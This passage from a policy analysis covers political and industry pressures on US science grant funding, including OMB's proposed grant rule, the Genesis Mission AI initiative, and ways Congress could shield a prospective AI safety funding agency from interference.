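In a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September, Congress barred OMB from completing this rule or a similar one until 11 December. Later in September, the White House considered an order that would let political appointees, including OMB's director, Russell Vought, veto NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, objected, and within days the White House was backing away, Akin's newsletter reported.

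The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, also resisted tighter political control of grants, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Is Trump's Draft Executive Order on NIH Grants?*, which is based on newspaper reports. He had defended cancelling grants he considered ideological. If the account is right, an agency head can share a president's politics and still protect the agency, but the president can replace them.

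Other agencies have tried to adopt parts of the blocked rule. Inside Higher Ed reported that more than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November about the NSF, NASA, the Energy Department and others. The NSF has since dropped the provisions that were based only on OMB's proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the biologists' organisation AIBS.

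### A new plan for science and the Genesis Mission

On 21 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, published a plan to move money away from "slow consensus peer review" (White House, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, 2026). He wants agencies to support individual scientists instead of favouring established universities, and to create more organisations like X-Labs and DARPA. He also recommends golden tickets for unusual proposals. Agencies had 90 days to say how they would carry out his main priorities.

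Kratsios argues that more spending has not led to more breakthroughs, and that a few anonymous, unpaid reviewers have too much power over what counts as legitimate science (McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*). The evidence on peer review supports some of his criticism, since panels struggle to rank good proposals. This is a reason to try other expert methods, but it doesn't show that political appointees would choose better. Golden tickets also did no better than random choice in Wang's test on AI papers.

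Democrats on the House science committee asked Kratsios whether his office was interfering in NSF awards. He denied that it reviewed individual grants, though one member said his office had been told otherwise. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) also reports that the NSF was holding up nearly $1 billion in grants. Kratsios said he did not know the details.

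The plan's main programme is the Genesis Mission, a $5 billion effort to speed up science with AI. The White House wants it to double the productivity of American research. It will fund datasets, research awards and laboratories with money from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. But total federal research spending is due to fall in 2027.

Nearly 300 projects have received money so far. Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the programme that had awarded a grant he hoped to renew was ending. According to Riddle in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, he then won Genesis money to design genomes with AI, which his laboratory was already doing. Such genomes could lead to new medicines, but somebody should also check whether the software could help design a pathogen.

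The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that the Genesis Mission's research is worthwhile but that the initiative is mainly about economic competition. It is not a safety programme, and it doesn't share Acemoglu's aim of making workers more capable. Even if the government spread the $5 billion over five years, it would spend more than nine times as much on the mission each year as it spends on AI safety, by the generous estimate given earlier. The mission shows how quickly a president can move existing budgets to AI. A later president could do the same for safety, but the next one could undo it.

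### Politicians could redefine "safety"

The word "safety" is broad enough for each administration to use it differently. The August 2025 order condemns the NSF for funding AI "censorship tools". Their developers might say the tools protected the public from false or harmful content. An AI safety agency could face the same dispute over a project to stop chatbots spreading lies about elections.

BBQ, which tests chatbots for stereotypes and was partly funded by NSF grants, is another likely target. OMB's proposed ban covers only DEI practices that break discrimination law, so it wouldn't clearly apply to such a test. But an appointee could refuse to fund such a test for failing to advance the president's priorities. The government has already renamed the American AI Safety Institute twice, dropping "safety" from its name.

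Keyword screening could also flag technical work by accident. In September 2026 researchers sued the NIH, claiming that it checks grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms, including "gender" (Truthout's *Don’t Be Fooled*). A similar list for AI might include "bias", which can mean prejudice but is also a standard statistical term.

An agency meant to steer technology can't avoid politics entirely, because somebody has to choose the direction. Elected officials could reasonably decide how much to spend on protecting against cyberattacks, pathogens or loss of control over AI. Letting them choose individual projects is riskier, because they could reject one whose likely results would embarrass them or a friendly company.

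An agency for pro-worker AI would be even easier to redirect. One administration might count tools that help American factories compete as pro-worker, and the next might count only tools that unions support.

### Companies could set the agenda

AI companies would have a different kind of influence, because they have the models, computing power and experts that the agency needs. They could offer computing credits for work on reliability, which helps them sell products, and nothing for tests that might delay a launch. The agency's priorities could then move towards the companies' interests even if every reviewer were honest and had no financial ties.

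In 2018 the NIH stopped a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after an internal review found that staff at its alcohol institute had sought money from drinks companies and discussed the study with them. The companies were to pay most of the cost through the NIH's charitable foundation. The contacts made it hard to trust any result from the trial.

There is no comparable evidence that AI companies have captured a public safety funder. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, so the project has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the awards. The White House plan does seek closer ties with private industry, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press called it a golden age for corporations.

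One provision of OMB's proposed rule would help a little by requiring recipients to disclose whether anyone working on a proposal or grant had recently worked for the agency that awards it. But it wouldn't cover people who move from an AI company to the agency. A safety agency would need to publish its staff's recent employers and its meetings with companies. It could also put company donations into a common fund, so that donors couldn't choose the topics it funds.

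### Protections and their costs

Protecting the agency from politicians can make AI companies more likely to capture it. An agency that elected officials can't easily overrule has to rely on experts, and many AI experts have ties to those companies. The table compares ways to make an agency more independent.

| Protection | What it makes harder | What it costs in accountability |
| --- | --- | --- |
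| Fixed term for the director | Replacing the director after an election | A poor director may stay for years |
| Money for several years | Starving the agency through one budget | Congress has fewer chances to correct mistakes |
| The National Academy of Sciences as host | Giving orders to the people who choose projects | Voters can't remove the people in charge |
| Joint funding by several countries | Closing the programme from one capital | Each government can blame the others for failure |
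| Published criteria, written reasons and appeals | Rejecting or cancelling grants without explanation | Little, though decisions take longer |

Fixed terms have a mixed record. NSF directors serve six-year terms, which can extend beyond one president's, but Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned in April 2025, more than a year early, while the administration was cutting the agency's grants and staff. Congress can try to prevent a president from dismissing an agency head without good cause, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a rule for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

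A pocket rescission doesn't work on money that lasts several years, because the president can't just wait for it to expire. OMB's proposed rule also encourages multiyear grants. But funding a whole grant upfront only partly protects a university, because the university normally withdraws the money as the work proceeds. The August 2025 order directs agencies to make recipients get the agency's permission before withdrawing money.

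The order exempts some awards from termination at will, including those under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Congress could write a similar exemption for safety grants that still allows termination for fraud or failure to do the work.

A private host would be harder for a president to control, but Congress could still close it. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 as a private non-profit, and later funded it two years in advance to limit political pressure. In 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of that money at President Trump's request, and the corporation has since closed. The Academy that Kiley's bill would put in charge earns much of its income from federal contracts, so an administration could pressure it by cancelling them.

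Joint funding reduces the risk that a programme loses all its money. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year and never returns. A programme with one funder then has a 41% chance of losing everything within five years. With five equal funders that decide independently, the chance is about 1%, although the average loss is the same. In practice, the protection could be weaker, because the United States might pay much more than the others and American politics could influence elections abroad. OMB's proposed limits on foreign collaboration could also make American participation harder.

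The Federation of American Scientists suggests procedural protections that would leave officials with more of their power. If an agency insisted on political review, appointees would have 30 days to act, after which the award would normally go ahead. They could apply only criteria that the agency had published before the application deadline, and would have to explain a rejection in writing. An agency that wanted to cancel a grant would have to give the scientist 90 days' notice and a right to appeal. The Federation regards these as minimum protections and would prefer no political review.

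These rules wouldn't stop a determined president, but they would make interference visible and easier to challenge. For an AI safety agency, they would work best if Congress voted openly on how much to spend on each danger and left the choice of projects to experts.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats had won 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by mid-November, with some races still undecided, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). In January they can take over the committees that write spending bills. Rosa DeLauro, who is due to lead the House committee, insists that the final spending agreement for 2027 must block OMB's grant rule. Akin expects her and Patty Murray, her Senate counterpart, to seek limits on pocket rescissions as well (*The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

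The Democrats still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, five more than the Democrats' 55. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. They also lost an ally when Collins was defeated in November.

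The September stopgap is an encouraging precedent. It passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), well above two-thirds in both. But it also kept the government open, so many members may have voted for it without caring about the grant rule, and President Trump may have signed it for the same reason. Vetoing a spending bill over a rider could shut down the government, whereas he could easily veto a separate bill to protect grants.

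Timing is a more immediate problem. The block on OMB's rule ends on 11 December, before the new Congress meets, and none of the proposed spending bills would extend it, according to *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal by a society of geneticists. OMB must then respond to the comments before it can complete the rule, and it would probably face lawsuits. The new Congress could vote to cancel a finished rule, but the president could veto that too.

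According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), OMB has asked for another stopgap until 31 March, which would let the new majorities write the final spending bills. Those bills could include riders that protect peer review and set aside money for AI safety grants at the NSF or NIST. Congress is more likely to do this than to create a new agency, which would need its own law. President Trump would probably choose that agency's first director. Congress could start with grants at existing agencies and create a separate funder later, but until then the grants would need protection in each year's spending law.
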